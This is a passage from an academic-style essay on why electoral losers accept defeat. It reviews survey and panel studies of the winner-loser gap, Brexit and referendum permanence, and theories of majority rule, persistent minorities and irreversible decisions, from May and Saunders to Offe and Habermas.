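Dawson attributes 27 percent of the growth (margin of error 15 to 47 percent) to the decline of democratic institutions within countries. He reasons that weaker courts and civil liberties leave losers less protected from majority decisions, so defeat harms them more. The index he uses also covers the quality of elections, so losers may also be reacting to a smaller chance of winning next time. The estimate holds only if nothing else drove both trends. He found no clear role for political polarisation, although it rose over the same period.

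Winning or losing affects people's views on democratic norms much less than their satisfaction with democracy. Tomic and colleagues compared winners and losers after 35 elections in 30 countries. On a five-point scale, winners were 0.33 points more satisfied with democracy than losers, or 0.19 points once the researchers adjusted for the size of the party each person voted for. After the same adjustment, the gap was only 0.06 points both on whether the majority should prevail over minority rights and on whether it is good to have a strong leader who bends the rules.

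Among people with little hostility towards other parties, winners and losers were about equally satisfied with democracy. Among the most hostile, the gap was about half a point, mainly because the losers were so dissatisfied. But the most hostile winners and losers were no further apart on norms than the least hostile.

These comparisons cannot show whether losing changed anyone's mind, since supporters of the losing parties may already have been different. Tomic and colleagues therefore looked at two cases where the outcome became known while a survey was under way. In New Zealand in October 2017, the small party New Zealand First unexpectedly chose to govern with Labour instead of National, which had won the most seats. National voters interviewed after the announcement were 0.3 points less satisfied with democracy than those interviewed before it. Labour voters were no more satisfied after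 it than before.

Neither group changed its view of majorities and minorities, but Labour voters became more favourable to a leader who bends the rules. In Chile in 2021, Gabriel Boric's victory raised trust in the government among his own voters by 0.63 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Trust did not fall among his opponent's voters, and neither side's support for democratic norms changed.

The answers to the questions about norms are better evidence about winners than about losers, because a loser who wants the law to protect minorities against the majority is looking after his own interests and might still refuse to accept the election. Tomic and colleagues suggest that their result may mean either that citizens are more principled than researchers expected, or that they are shrewd enough to keep limits on power that will protect them when their own side loses. The second explanation extends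 Przeworski's argument from parties to voters, and as Tomic and colleagues note, it works only if people believe that winners and losers could soon change places.

The gap between winners and losers seems to be more than an immediate reaction to the result. *Sore losers on election night?* (Bäckström, 2025) used 21 European survey samples that happened to be collected while election results were coming in. Where the government changed hands, a new gap appeared only after a few weeks, and traces of the old one remained until then. Bäckström suggests that voters gradually take their cue from politicians, the media and people around them, though he did not test this directly.

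The delay may also help explain a contrary result. *Is there really a Winner-Loser Gap in Satisfaction with Democracy?* compares answers given just before and just after the announcement of a new coalition, and reports little effect of winning or losing. A comparison over a few days could easily miss a change that takes weeks.

### Losing again and again

If losers are patient because they expect a turn in power, people whose party governed recently should take defeat better than people whose party never governs. Curini, Jou and Memoli (2012) tested this in 31 countries by accounting for earlier wins and losses. According to Leiter, Clark and Clark's summary in *Winners and Losers Reconsidered*, the study found that short-term losers were more satisfied than long-term losers. Loveless (2020) likewise reports that an earlier victory made losers less dissatisfied. Both results are in the direction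 Przeworski's argument predicts, but the effect seems small, since Curini and colleagues call this part of the relationship "marginal".

According to Farrer and Zingher, *Consenting to Lose or Expecting to Win?* (Chu, Chang and Wu, 2014) showed that people whose parties had lost several times in a row were less satisfied than people whose parties had lost once.

Both findings concern satisfaction, so they do not show that repeated losers are less willing to accept an election result. They also may not show that repeated defeat causes dissatisfaction. Supporters of small or radical parties lose more often than others, and many may have disliked the system before they first voted. In Tomic and colleagues' figures, for example, the size of a person's party accounted for over 40 percent of the gap in satisfaction. The best test would follow the same voters through a series of defeats and compare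 them with voters of similar views whose party won at least once.

Past defeats are also only an indirect measure of what people expect. Two voters may both have lost three elections, but one's party has gained votes each time while the other's has shrunk. Przeworski's argument is about expectations, so researchers would need to ask losers directly how likely they think their side is to win next time.

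Expectations can also make a defeat worse. Umit studied the Brexit referendum in *Disconfirmed Winning Expectations Decrease Voter Satisfaction with Democracy* and argues that dissatisfaction comes from losing after expecting to win. Umit is concerned with expectations about the vote just held, while Przeworski is concerned with the next one. But the next vote will also be held eventually, so a party that keeps its supporters patient by promising them victory next time may face angrier supporters if it loses again.

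*As time goes by the same sentiments apply* reports that both winners' and losers' satisfaction with democracy stays fairly stable between elections, under various kinds of electoral system. This fits Przeworski's argument less well, because losers should grow more patient as the next election approaches and they have less time left to wait. Voters may not consider how long they have to wait, or they may consider it when deciding whether to obey but not when an interviewer asks them about democracy.

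People who feel they always lose may turn against the rules instead of any single result. *Considerations of American Democracy, Feeling Like a Loser* describes an experiment in which prompting Americans to think about how their democracy works and how their government is designed made them more likely to say they were on the losing side of politics. People who felt this way were more likely to support changing how the country conducts elections, whichever party they preferred. Wanting new rules is compatible with consent, since a loser can campaign for them peacefully, but it suggests that persistent minorities may accept a result while rejecting the system that produced it.

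### A vote with no rematch

Unlike general elections, referendums usually have no date or deadline for the next vote. Nadeau and colleagues write that a referendum produces losers "who cannot hope to have a next chance to become winners", so Brexit is a natural case for studying the effects of permanent defeat.

Leave won with 51.9 percent of the vote. More than 4.1 million people then signed a petition for a second referendum, whose result would count only with a 60 percent majority and 75 percent turnout. The government replied that it had to respect the decision. In the July survey, 53 percent of Remain voters wanted the government not to accept the result, and 10 percent were undecided.

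Only 37 percent of Remain voters accepted the result, compared with 58 percent of losers in Canada in 1988. Nadeau and colleagues suggest that this is because Canada was joining a trade agreement, while the United Kingdom was leaving a much larger economic and political partnership. But the survey questions also differed, since only the British one offered a specific alternative to accepting the result, a second referendum. The British referendum was also not legally binding, so Remain voters who knew this could ask the government to ignore the result without asking anyone to break a rule, though Nadeau and colleagues doubt that many knew. With so many differences, nobody can say how much of the 21-point gap is due to permanence.

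The defeat also probably did not look permanent in July 2016. The UK was still in the European Union and had not begun the formal process of leaving. Many of those who refused to accept the result may have done so because they thought they could still reverse it. Hope of winning later would then have made them less willing to accept defeat, much as it led the California regents to reopen the dispute over the loyalty oath at one meeting after another. Przeworski's losers wait because they know when their next chance will come, but Remain voters had to create one by contesting the result.

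The Remain voters who accepted the result were less angry than other Remain voters and knew more about the European Union. They were also less attached to it, more inclined to think it decided too many things, and more likely to have made up their minds in the last week of the campaign. Most of these differences mean that the result was, in Przeworski's terms, a smaller defeat for them, so the survey supports his point about stakes better than his point about the next election.

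Anger could be a result of rejecting the outcome rather than a cause. *Losers’ consent and emotions in the aftermath of the Brexit referendum* addresses this with an experiment that made some participants angry and others happy. Anger made losers less willing to accept the process as legitimate. The study covers the 2019 general election as well as the referendum, and angry losers were generally less accepting. This gives some support to Nadeau and colleagues, who expect losers of ordinary elections to behave much like losers of a referendum.

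Panel studies, which interview the same people repeatedly, are better at showing what a vote changed. *When Populists Win*, by Fahey, Allen and Alarian, uses panels from the United Kingdom around the Brexit referendum and from Germany around the 2017 election, when the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) did well. In both countries, satisfaction with democracy fell among people who had not supported the populist side. But the AfD did not enter the government in 2017, and its opponents could vote against it again at the next election. Because satisfaction fell even after this reversible setback, the fall after Brexit is weak evidence that permanence was the cause.

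By 2023 the defeat looked much more final, because none of the three main parties in Great Britain was offering to rejoin the European Union or hold another vote. Brussels Signal's *UK's Leave voters enjoy Brexit afterglow, study finds* (2023) reports research by Sivathasan, who found that the pro-European side was still dissatisfied. Sivathasan thought this dissatisfaction might in time lead to apathy and lower political participation, especially among younger voters.

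If he is right, people who lose for good may be more likely to withdraw from politics than to rebel. They would still comply, and a government might notice only lower turnout. But he was giving a warning, not reporting a finding, and young people may also lose interest in politics for reasons unrelated to Brexit.

Referendums also differ in whether a later vote could reverse the result. The Scots who wanted independence lost in 2014, but Scotland stayed in the United Kingdom, so a later majority could still choose to leave. If they had won, their opponents could not have restored the union by a Scottish vote alone. The opponents of Stuttgart 21, a rail project that involved demolishing parts of the city's listed station, lost a referendum in 2011, and no later vote could undo the demolition. Defeat is therefore more likely to be final for voters who wanted to keep something than for voters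 who wanted to change it. Surveys that treat all referendum losers alike will miss this difference.

### Fair votes and bad results

Two simpler explanations of why losers accept or reject a result don't depend on whether they could win next time. Losers may accept a result because they think the vote was fair, or reject it because it hurts them.

Van der Eijk and Rose, writing about the Brexit referendum, argue that losers find it hard to accept that they were in the minority unless they believe the vote was legitimate and properly run. Nadeau and colleagues also conclude that people who accept defeat tend to judge democracy by its procedures, but their evidence is indirect. It rests largely on the finding that losers who accepted the result did better on four true-or-false questions about the European Union, such as whether Switzerland is a member. Someone may answer such questions correctly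 and still think the referendum was unfair.

The German experiment suggests instead that the result matters. Every invented outcome came from an election, and nothing in the descriptions suggested fraud, but people's ratings still changed with who governed. Raising the share of cabinet posts held by a person's most disliked party from nothing to half lowered acceptance by 2.2 points on the ten-point scale and raised the likelihood of protest by 2.1. The same increase for their favourite party raised acceptance by only 0.69. The number of parties in the government made little difference, as did whether the largest party was one of them.

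Of the two most hostile camps, Green supporters reacted more strongly to having the other party in government. They rated results without the AfD in government 5.5 on average, and results with it 2.5. AfD supporters lowered their average rating only from 5.0 to 4.4 when the Greens were in government.

Dislike may not be the whole explanation. Blais and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have objected to a government because they thought it dangerous to democracy. A Green voter who believes that the AfD would make itself hard to remove has the reason for refusing defeat that Przeworski describes, but would give the same low rating as one who simply detests the party. The survey included no question about motives, so its results fit either explanation.

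Fairness and self-interest are also hard to separate because losers judge fairness differently from winners. *The Dynamics of Electoral Integrity* (2019), a study based on interviews with Americans before and after elections, cites earlier research in which losers were more likely to suspect their opponents of wrongdoing. If defeat itself makes a vote look unfair, a survey that finds a link between perceived fairness and acceptance may not show that perceived fairness leads people to accept the result.

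Experiments avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time. In *How to be Gracious about Political Loss*, Esaiasson, Arnesen and Werner gave some losers in a policy dispute a message from a leader of their own party reminding them of the rules of the game. In three experiments with 4,700 people in Norway and Sweden, such messages could improve losers' opinion of how the decision was made.

People who think better of the process do not necessarily become more willing to accept its decisions. *S.I. 3 Effects on losers*, a set of tables from an experiment with messages of this kind, reports willingness to accept a decision and willingness to comply with it separately. In the first study, a general message about being a good loser raised acceptance by 0.13 points and compliance by 0.06, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate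 effect, but they are a reason not to assume that people who approve of a procedure will obey its decisions.

### How an experiment could isolate permanence

The effect of permanence is hard to study in real votes because permanent decisions usually also harm the losers more. A tax that lasts forever takes more money than one that the next parliament repeals. If people resist the permanent tax more strongly, they may be reacting to the larger total rather than to losing the chance to repeal it.

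An experiment could keep losers' expected total loss the same whether or not a rule can be repealed. Suppose that small groups vote on a rule that costs the losing side tokens, exchangeable for money, in each of ten rounds. In one version, the rule costs each loser 6 tokens a round and nobody can repeal it, so each loses 60 tokens. In the other, it costs 8 tokens a round, but new members join after the fifth round and the group votes again, with an even chance of repeal. Each loser then loses 40 tokens in the first five rounds and has an even chance of losing another 40, so the expected loss is also 60.

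Each loser then decides whether to pay or refuse, and refusing leads to a dispute that costs everyone something. Przeworski's model counts only expected payoffs, so it predicts that losers will pay equally often in both versions. If they pay more often when a second vote is coming, then having another chance matters to them apart from its expected payoff. Permanent decisions would then be harder to accept than expected payoffs alone suggest.

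The researchers could tell consent from compliance by letting some participants secretly refuse to pay, without penalty. Those who still pay are not doing so out of fear. The researchers could also ask all the losers how likely they think repeal is, since people may act on a mistaken estimate.

A further version would test whether losers care more about being able to change a rule or about being able to undo its effects. The group votes again after the fifth round and may repeal the rule, but the losers keep losing tokens even if it does. If losers accept this almost as readily as a decision they can fully undo, being able to vote again is what matters to them. If they resist it as much as the permanent rule, a promise of future elections will do little to reconcile people to a decision with lasting effects.

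Losing tokens is a poor substitute for losing one's citizenship or the landscape one grew up in, so researchers would also need surveys about realistic decisions. They could describe the same power station or treaty to all respondents, telling half that parliament will review it in five years and half that nobody will be able to undo it. Such a survey would measure only what people say they would do. Keeping the total loss equal between the groups would also be harder than with tokens, because people who read that a decision is final will also imagine living with it for longer.

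## Does the chance of winning later make defeat fair, and what of groups that never win?

A party can have good reason to wait for the next election without having a duty to wait. In Przeworski's coin-toss game, an opposition too weak to win a fight does best to stay quiet even if it has almost no chance of winning office, and few people would call its defeat fair. Whether losers ought to accept a result is a moral question, but a common answer relies on the same two facts as Przeworski's explanation, that there will be another vote and that it can change the outcome. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

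1. Everyone's vote counts equally.
2. Today's losers have a real chance of being in the majority later.
3. A later majority can change what today's majority decides.
4. So when one side loses, the other is taking its turn, and the losers have not become its subjects.

A subject, in this sense, lives under other people's decisions with no comparable prospect of making decisions that bind them. The conclusion follows only if taking turns on equal terms is an acceptable way for people who disagree to live together. That seems right for taxes or school curricula, but it is wrong for slavery, which would be no fairer if two groups took turns enslaving each other. Gosepath (2001), in *Democracy out of Reason?*, accordingly accepts majority rule only where everyone's basic rights and political equality are secure.

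A well-known mathematical result, published by Kenneth May in 1952, supports Premise 1. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller 2015) explains it. May showed that for votes between two options, simple majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions. The outcome must not depend on who cast which vote, and the rule must treat both options the same way. One changed vote must be enough to break a tie, and extra support must never hurt an option.

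The condition that options be on an equal footing also matters for premise 3. If repealing a law takes two-thirds of the votes, slightly more than a third is enough to keep it, so its supporters' votes count for more than their opponents'. In *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, Hohnerlein defends simple majorities in ordinary legislation partly on this ground, since a new majority can then change the law without the old one's permission.

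But May's conditions apply only to the voting rule, so a rule can meet all of them while the same 40 people lose every vote. The theorem also leaves out rules that involve chance. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, proposes "lottery voting", in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn ballot decides. This also treats voters equally, and it would give those 40 people a 40 percent chance of winning each vote. Equality alone therefore does not justify majority rule, and much of the argument depends on the other two premises.

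Premise 3 holds only if a decision is both revisable and reversible, at least in the respects that matter to the losers. Hohnerlein distinguishes the obstacles to revising and reversing a decision by whether they are intended. People who write a constitution deliberately bind later generations, whereas factual limits on change are usually a side effect of some other decision.

### Taking turns and correcting mistakes

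People value revisable decisions for two reasons. One is that opponents can take turns winning. Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who wrote on democracy in the 1920s, held that today's minority can be tomorrow's majority, and Hohnerlein treats this idea as central to democracy.

Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, connected this idea with two bodies of theory that had seemed to conflict. Pluralists thought democracies are stable when people's loyalties overlap, so that opponents on one issue are allies on another. Social choice theorists, who study mathematically how groups combine their members' preferences, had found that majority decisions can be unstable. Miller observed that the preference patterns pluralists thought good for stability are essentially the ones that make majority decisions unstable.

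Suppose a town has three wards of equal size and can afford only one of a park, a library or a swimming pool. North ward's voters rank them park, library, pool; East's rank them library, pool, park; and South's rank them pool, park, library. North and South together prefer the park to the library, North and East prefer the library to the pool, and East and South prefer the pool to the park. Whatever the town chooses, two wards would both prefer the same alternative. This is called a majority cycle, and each ward would lose only one of the three votes between pairs of options.

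Miller (1992) proves in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* that nobody can lose every contest when majority preferences form a cycle. If someone did, the majority's ranking would be the reverse of that person's ranking. One person's ranking contains no cycle, so the majority's would not either.

A cycle gives every loser some hope, but the result may then depend on which two options are voted on last. Grofman and Uhlaner distinguish accepting particular outcomes from accepting the rules of the game, which helps clarify what that hope is worth. Miller suggests that losers will keep to the rules because outcomes are easy to overturn, but the California regents' dispute over the loyalty oath shows that they do not always do so.

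The other reason for valuing revisability is that majorities make mistakes. In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville described the ability to make mistakes and repair them as the great privilege of the Americans. The American philosopher John Dewey wanted citizens to treat policies as working hypotheses and revise them after seeing the results. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom Hohnerlein quotes, thought a decision should be only a "caesura", or pause, in a continuing discussion. Melissa Schwartzberg continues this tradition in *Democracy and Legal Change*, where she objects to unamendable laws because the people who make them are fallible.

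The two reasons usually support the same institutions, but either can apply without the other. Saunders imagines a society of two equal groups that can divide five units of welfare either three to two or two to three. Neither division is a mistake, so there is nothing to correct, but the group that got two has a good claim to get three next time. Even when people agree, as Gosepath remarks, "We might all be wrong." If everyone votes for a policy that turns out badly, nobody lost the vote or is waiting for a turn, but everyone has reason to want to reverse the decision.

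Taking turns in office and correcting mistakes can also happen separately. A party that never leaves office may study its failures carefully and correct them, though its opponents never get a turn. Two parties may alternate regularly and repeal each other's laws without checking whether the laws worked. Taking turns requires votes frequent enough for the losers to wait, whereas correcting a mistake requires a vote after the evidence has come in. If a policy causes harm only after thirty years, the losers may have held office several times before anyone knew there was a mistake to correct.

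Taking turns is the more important reason for losers in particular, because winners have just as much reason to want a mistaken policy changed. But taking turns can also help correct mistakes. Saunders points out that if a minority that happens to be right occasionally gets its way, others can see that it was right and may listen to it in future. A minority that never wins has no chance to show this.

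### How often does each person win?

Premise 2 seems to hold when voters' opinions are independent of one another. Suppose there are five voters, each equally likely to favour either side whatever the others think. You win if at least two of the other four agree with you, which happens in 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations of their opinions. You therefore win 68.75 percent of the time, and so does every other voter.

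Each voter's chance of being on the winning side falls towards one half as the electorate grows, and is about 54 percent with 101 voters choosing independently. Each voter still wins slightly more than half the time, and nobody knows beforehand who will lose.

If 100 voters instead form a bloc of 60 and a bloc of 40 with opposite preferences, the 60 outvote the 40 every time. The average voter now wins 60 percent of the time, more often than the average independent voter in the larger electorate. The divided society would therefore rank higher on a count of satisfied voters. Saunders compares the position of the 40 to being asked to settle a disagreement by tossing a coin they know is biased against them.

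*Inequality and majority rule* defends majority rule by proving that, under certain conditions, it leaves less inequality in voters' satisfaction than the alternatives. The paper supports the proof with a simulation and more than four decades of polling data. However, the result concerns how satisfaction is distributed after a vote. If the same people are dissatisfied every time, the inequalities will add up, even if each was as small as possible.

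Most societies lie somewhere between independent voters and two solid blocs. Where the divisions on different issues cut across each other, few people lose every time. Suppose each issue splits the voters 60 to 40, and a person's view on one issue is unrelated to their views on the others. Then 40 percent of voters lose on the first issue, 16 percent lose on the first two, and under 3 percent lose on the first four. Only about one voter in 9,500 loses on all of the first ten.

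The minority could start winning even if the two blocs remained. If 11 of the 60 side with the 40 on some issue, the minority has 51 votes. But on the issues that divide the blocs most deeply, there may not be 11 members of the majority willing to do so.

People can also lose every vote even when the majority keeps changing. In an example from Miller's 1992 paper, seven voters choose between four options, two at a time. Six of them form three pairs. The two voters in each pair share a ranking, which differs from those of the other pairs. The seventh voter's ranking is the reverse of the order that the majority votes produce. Every contest ends four to three, and each of the six wins at least some contests. The seventh loses all of them, although the others have not joined together against that voter.

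### What is unfair about always losing

Saunders adapts a 1983 example from the British political theorist Peter Jones. Three-quarters of a society are economizers, who want whatever is cheapest, and one quarter are aesthetes, who would pay more for clean streets, trees and less pollution. The society faces four decisions that divide the two groups. Under majority rule the economizers win all four, which seems unfair to the aesthetes. If the society tossed a coin each time, the aesthetes could expect to win two, which seems too many for a quarter of the population; the fair number seems to be one. Saunders counts Jones among those who favour some proportionality of this kind.

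It is hard for a majority to arrange this informally. Saunders points out that even if all the economizers agree that the aesthetes should win sometimes, they have no way of coordinating which of them will switch sides and when. Lottery voting would give the aesthetes an average of one win in four decisions, but with a one-in-four chance each time, they would still lose all four 32 percent of the time.

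Defenders of majority rule can reply that a fair procedure gives people equal influence, not equal success. The aesthetes had the same votes as everyone else but failed to persuade enough people. *Authority, Equality and Democracy* similarly bases fairness on an equal distribution of political power. Frequent defeat is not always a sign of unfairness either. Miller describes a paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which most voters lose on most issues. With five voters and three issues, the first two voters can be in the majority every time while each of the other three joins them on a different issue. Those three make up most of the electorate and each loses on two of the three issues, but no one is oppressing them.

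Saunders accepts that the standard is influence, but denies that majority rule always meets it. If five of nine voters always vote together, it makes no difference how the other four vote. The four may sometimes get what they want because the five want it too, but not because of their own votes. Luxembourg's vote also made no difference in the European Economic Community in 1958. It had one vote out of 17, and a measure needed 12 to pass. The other five members each had two or four votes, so their votes for a measure always added up to an even number and could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the result.

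Saunders's test works less well for the blocs of 60 and 40. Switching any one person's vote would not change the result, so by this test the 60 have no more influence than the 40, although they get everything they want. A standard measure of voting power doesn't reveal the problem either. It is the probability that a person's vote is decisive if everyone else votes independently and is equally likely to choose either side, and on that assumption all 100 voters are equal.

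Abizadeh (2021), in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that such views leave out the power of numbers. A member of the larger bloc is powerful because many others want the same thing, even though no one of them is needed. Members of a persistent minority lack that power, however many votes they each have. For Abizadeh, this is an inequality of power as well as of success, so the appeal to equal influence supports the minority's case.

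Others explain the wrong differently. Charles Beitz, in *Political Equality* (1989), asks whether people could reasonably refuse the terms on which they take part in politics. On this view, a minority cannot object merely because it loses, but it can object to arrangements that predictably put its important interests at risk. Lani Guinier, an American civil rights lawyer, was concerned with Black citizens who had won seats on local councils and were then outvoted by a white bloc. She thought a majority that never has to take turns has a weaker claim to be obeyed. Thomas Christiano, who defends majority rule in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), holds that democracy lets all citizens see that society treats their interests as equal. A group that nearly always loses can see that its interests are not treated this way, so democracy has less authority over it.

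Beitz could tell the aesthetes that an ugly street threatens nothing vital and that they should put up with it. Guinier and Abizadeh would take their complaint more seriously, because the aesthetes never get a turn and are too few to change that. A student thesis, *How to Justify Democracy to the “Constant Losers”*, puts most weight on whether such groups have a voice in public debate. That voice is worth having, but if a group argues its case for decades without changing a single vote, it would be reasonable to doubt that anyone is listening.

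Abizadeh argues that democratic equality sometimes requires formally unequal institutions such as federalism, under which a national minority may be the majority in its own region. Federalism helps only groups that live close together, and it can leave new minorities inside each region. *When Should the Majority Rule?* distinguishes limits on majorities that are essential to liberal democracy from those that harm it. A bill of rights protects individuals, for example, but other limits protect armies, monarchies or religious authorities that are already powerful.

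Requiring larger majorities, which is meant to protect minorities, can even hurt the minority that most needs help. Suppose three parties have 40, 35 and 25 seats. Under simple majority rule, any two of them can pass a law, so the smallest party is as useful a partner as the others. If a law needs 67 votes, the two larger parties are the only pair that can pass it, and they don't need the smallest party's votes.

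Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, answers Abizadeh by proposing frequent referendums, a remedy that keeps simple majority rule. Voters who lose an election may stay on the losing side until the next one, several years later. In referendums people vote issue by issue, and because everyone has several identities, members of a linguistic or religious minority will sometimes be in the majority. Stojanović argues that, under certain conditions, no such group will always lose.

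This is probably right about most groups and most votes. But a persistent minority is, by definition, one that keeps losing on the matters it cares about most. A linguistic minority that wins votes on pensions and motorways but loses every vote on the language of its schools still has a serious complaint. The surveys that found repeated losers somewhat less satisfied with democracy also did not separate groups that lose on what matters most to them from groups that lose on other issues.

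### Losing everything, and losing once for good

A group that is usually in the majority can also lose a single vote whose effects nobody can undo. Like a persistent minority, it cannot win back what it lost, though the two groups' situations differ in almost every other respect.

| | Outvoted on everything | Outvoted once on something permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Premise that fails | 2 (a real chance of a majority later) | 3 (a later majority can change the decision) |
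| What the next election offers | Probably another defeat | Perhaps office, but not what the group lost |
| Who may regret the decision | Mainly the minority | Losers, winners and people not yet born |
| Effect of crosscutting alliances | Some victories | No recovery of what is gone |

The earlier example of ten unrelated issues shows why alliances help in only one of these situations. Crosscutting divisions reduced the share of people who lose every vote from 40 percent to almost zero. But if the seventh vote is permanent, 40 percent of voters lose it for good, just as they would in a society of two blocs. Even if they win the other nine votes, which would make premise 2 true of them in general, they can't reopen the seventh.

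A permanent choice also ends the cycles that protected losers and gave every ward some hope. Suppose the town can build its swimming pool only by draining an old lake that nobody could restore. East and South outvote North and choose the pool over the park. Normally North could then join East to replace the pool with a library, which both prefer. Once the lake is gone, that majority still exists but can no longer get what it wants.

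Repeated votes are also harder on the people who want to prevent something permanent, because they have to win every time. Suppose the lake's defenders have a 60 percent chance of winning each vote, and their opponents can force a new vote every year. The defenders' chance of winning five votes in a row is less than 8 percent. Both sides have the same votes and the same right to ask for another ballot, so premise 1 holds throughout. But premise 3 is true only of the decisions the defenders win.

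Lottery voting can help persistent minorities, but it can also make permanent losses more likely. It gives an option that only 5 percent of voters support a 5 percent chance of winning. This may be tolerable for a tax, since the next draw will probably reverse it, but it is dangerous for an irreversible project. Over 14 draws, the project would have a more than 50 percent chance of winning at least once, even though majority rule would reject it every time.

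Alliances can help a group avoid permanent loss, but they have to work before the vote. A group that cares greatly about the lake can offer its support on other issues to people who care less about it, to build a majority for saving it. It can also ask for something in return for losing. Societies may even be able to take turns with permanent losses. If a country floods ten valleys for reservoirs over fifty years, and no region loses more than its share of them, people might reasonably consider this fair, even though none of the valleys will come back. Taking turns works when the losses are numerous and roughly comparable, but not for a decision that a society makes only once, or for something that its owners would not exchange for any number of victories elsewhere. The German political scientist Claus Offe questioned whether majorities should decide irreversible matters at all.

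A single vote can also turn its losers into a persistent minority, if the majority uses it to disenfranchise or expel them. Urfalino draws a limit of this kind from the historian Ernst Kantorowicz, one of the Berkeley professors who refused the loyalty oath. A committee may decide by majority whether a professor meets an established standard, such as competence, but Kantorowicz denied that a majority could add a political test for belonging to the university. As Urfalino puts it, the majority may not decide on what unites it with the minority. Premise 2 gives a further reason for that limit, because people whom a majority has excluded can't outvote it later.

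### Is a chance of winning the same as consent?

Even a loser who is very likely to win next time has not agreed to today's decision. People drafted by a fair lottery for military service had the same chance as everyone else, but they did not volunteer. Gosepath raises this objection against theories that derive democracy from self-government. Those theories work well when everyone agrees, because each person then obeys a rule they have accepted. When people disagree, the outvoted minority, however small, is not following "its own will as a rule".

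The objection is correct, but the numbered argument is that losing with a fair chance is fair, not that it amounts to consenting. The fairness of the defeat gives the losers a reason to consent, but they may still refuse, just as someone may refuse to pay after losing a fair bet.

Replacing majority rule with unanimity would not secure everyone's consent either, since a single objector could keep 99 other people under a law they reject. Kelsen thought that majority rule comes closest to freedom because it leaves fewer people in conflict with the law than any other rule. He also noticed, as Urfalino recalls, that a law binds the people who voted for it, who will feel constrained by it if they later change their minds. When enough of them do, the law can change to match their new view only if it is revisable.

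Gosepath himself doubts that majority rule has any deeper moral justification. He defends it as a practical necessity, since people need a government and will seldom all agree. He also requires the constitution to protect everyone's rights and prevent permanent minorities from emerging. Minorities can then accept defeat because they benefit from living under a just constitution. This is a good reason to obey, but it would apply equally under wise and just guardians who never held a vote. The prospect of winning gives losers a share in making the law, as well as the benefit of living under it.

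The argument from necessity is also weaker for some permanent decisions. A government has to set a budget this year, so somebody must lose, but it can often put off draining a lake, and if it waits, the town can still choose the pool later. A majority that could wait can't defend its decision by saying that the alternative was paralysis. Sometimes delay also does permanent harm, as when a species will die out unless the government acts. Some people will then lose for good whichever way the vote goes, and a majority vote may still be the fairest way to decide who.

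## When can a majority decision not be undone, and does it still bind the minority?

West Germans argued over this question in the early 1980s, because opponents of nuclear power and of new American missiles feared that neither policy could be reversed. The nuclear dispute had begun by 1975, when protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west. The utility never built the reactor. In 1978, in a case about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament and the government had to decide how to deal with the uncertain risks, and that judges should not substitute their own estimates.

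In December 1979 NATO decided to station new medium-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. Hundreds of thousands of West Germans demonstrated against the plan. In March 1983 voters kept Helmut Kohl's pro-deployment coalition in office. That September the novelist Heinrich Böll and others sat down to block the entrance to the missile depot at Mutlangen. The Bundestag approved the deployment in November.

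The protesters could hardly call the vote unfair, since they had just lost a general election in which the missiles were a leading issue. A better argument was that a majority could not settle this kind of matter for everyone.

### Offe's argument

Claus Offe concluded that the majority principle can claim no legitimacy unless decisions can be revised, according to *Die immanente Utopie der Gerechtigkeit* (2004), a portrait of him from the Humanistische Union. His essay on whether majority decisions create legitimacy appeared in Guggenberger and Offe (1984), *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the Limits of Majority Democracy"), a collection on the politics and sociology of majority rule. The portrait adds that his idea about revisability became famous and then a commonplace, and that it grew out of his sympathy with protest outside parliament.

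*Herausforderungen der Demokratie* (Offe, 2003) describes a general pattern in which a political institution's justification assumes certain social conditions and promises certain results. If the assumptions prove untrue, the institution has a weaker claim to bind people. The same reasoning applies to majority rule, which assumes that today's minority can win later and reverse the outcome. When a decision removes that possibility, the majority has less authority to make it.

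Offe's main example was nuclear waste. In a passage that Andrae quotes, he wrote that the waste will shape the living conditions of future generations for millennia, literally as a fact of nature. He put military and armaments decisions in the same category. He also doubted a second assumption, that voters form a national community with a common fate and, through their shared traditions, experience themselves as one.

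His remedies were mostly institutional. He suggested federal procedures, decentralisation and more proportional representation, and he wanted citizens to have a say in when to hold a vote and whether to settle a question by voting. But if citizens decide by majority which questions a majority may decide, the same people can win both votes.

The missile deployment proved reversible. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their land-based missiles of this range, and they had done so by the middle of 1991. But the protesters feared a nuclear war more than the missiles themselves, and no later majority could have reversed a war. Supporters of deployment thought the missiles made war less likely, so the claim of irreversibility rested on a disputed estimate of the probability of war. There was no such dispute about nuclear waste, because every operating reactor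 produces it.

### What a minority may do about it

In a 1983 essay on civil disobedience, Habermas considered what the losers may do when a decision binds them less strongly. He included reversibility among the conditions that majority rule must meet to legitimate decisions, and he defended people who break a law publicly and nonviolently to make the majority reconsider. He thought that they must accept the legal consequences, but that the state should not treat them as ordinary criminals.

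Habermas's argument supports blockading a depot but not disabling the launchers. Someone who blocks the gate for an afternoon and then pays the fine still recognises the Bundestag's decision as law, while a saboteur replaces that decision with his own.

Vobruba cites the constitutional lawyer Christoph Gusy, who also wrote for the 1984 volume, for the point that conflicts about the future become less dangerous if decisions are politically reversible. Taken literally, this is a weaker requirement than Offe's, because a parliament that abandons nuclear power has politically reversed its policy even if the waste remains.

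### Three conditions of acceptance

Vobruba applied the argument to the European Union. His three conditions for a minority to accept defeat are that the two sides have similar interests (content), that the minority can expect a reversal (time) and that the disagreement does not follow territorial lines (space). He thought all three matter more where the members have little sense of belonging together.

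Vobruba also includes the strength of people's interests under content. People who live beside a planned motorway through the Alps have far more at stake than most of those who want goods carried along it. Opponents of nuclear power believed they were defending everyone's vital interests, which also made defeat hard to accept. Democracies often deal with differences in how much people have at stake by not letting the majority decide the matter. As Vobruba notes, nobody would consider it democratic for a majority to decide whether a minority may use its own language.

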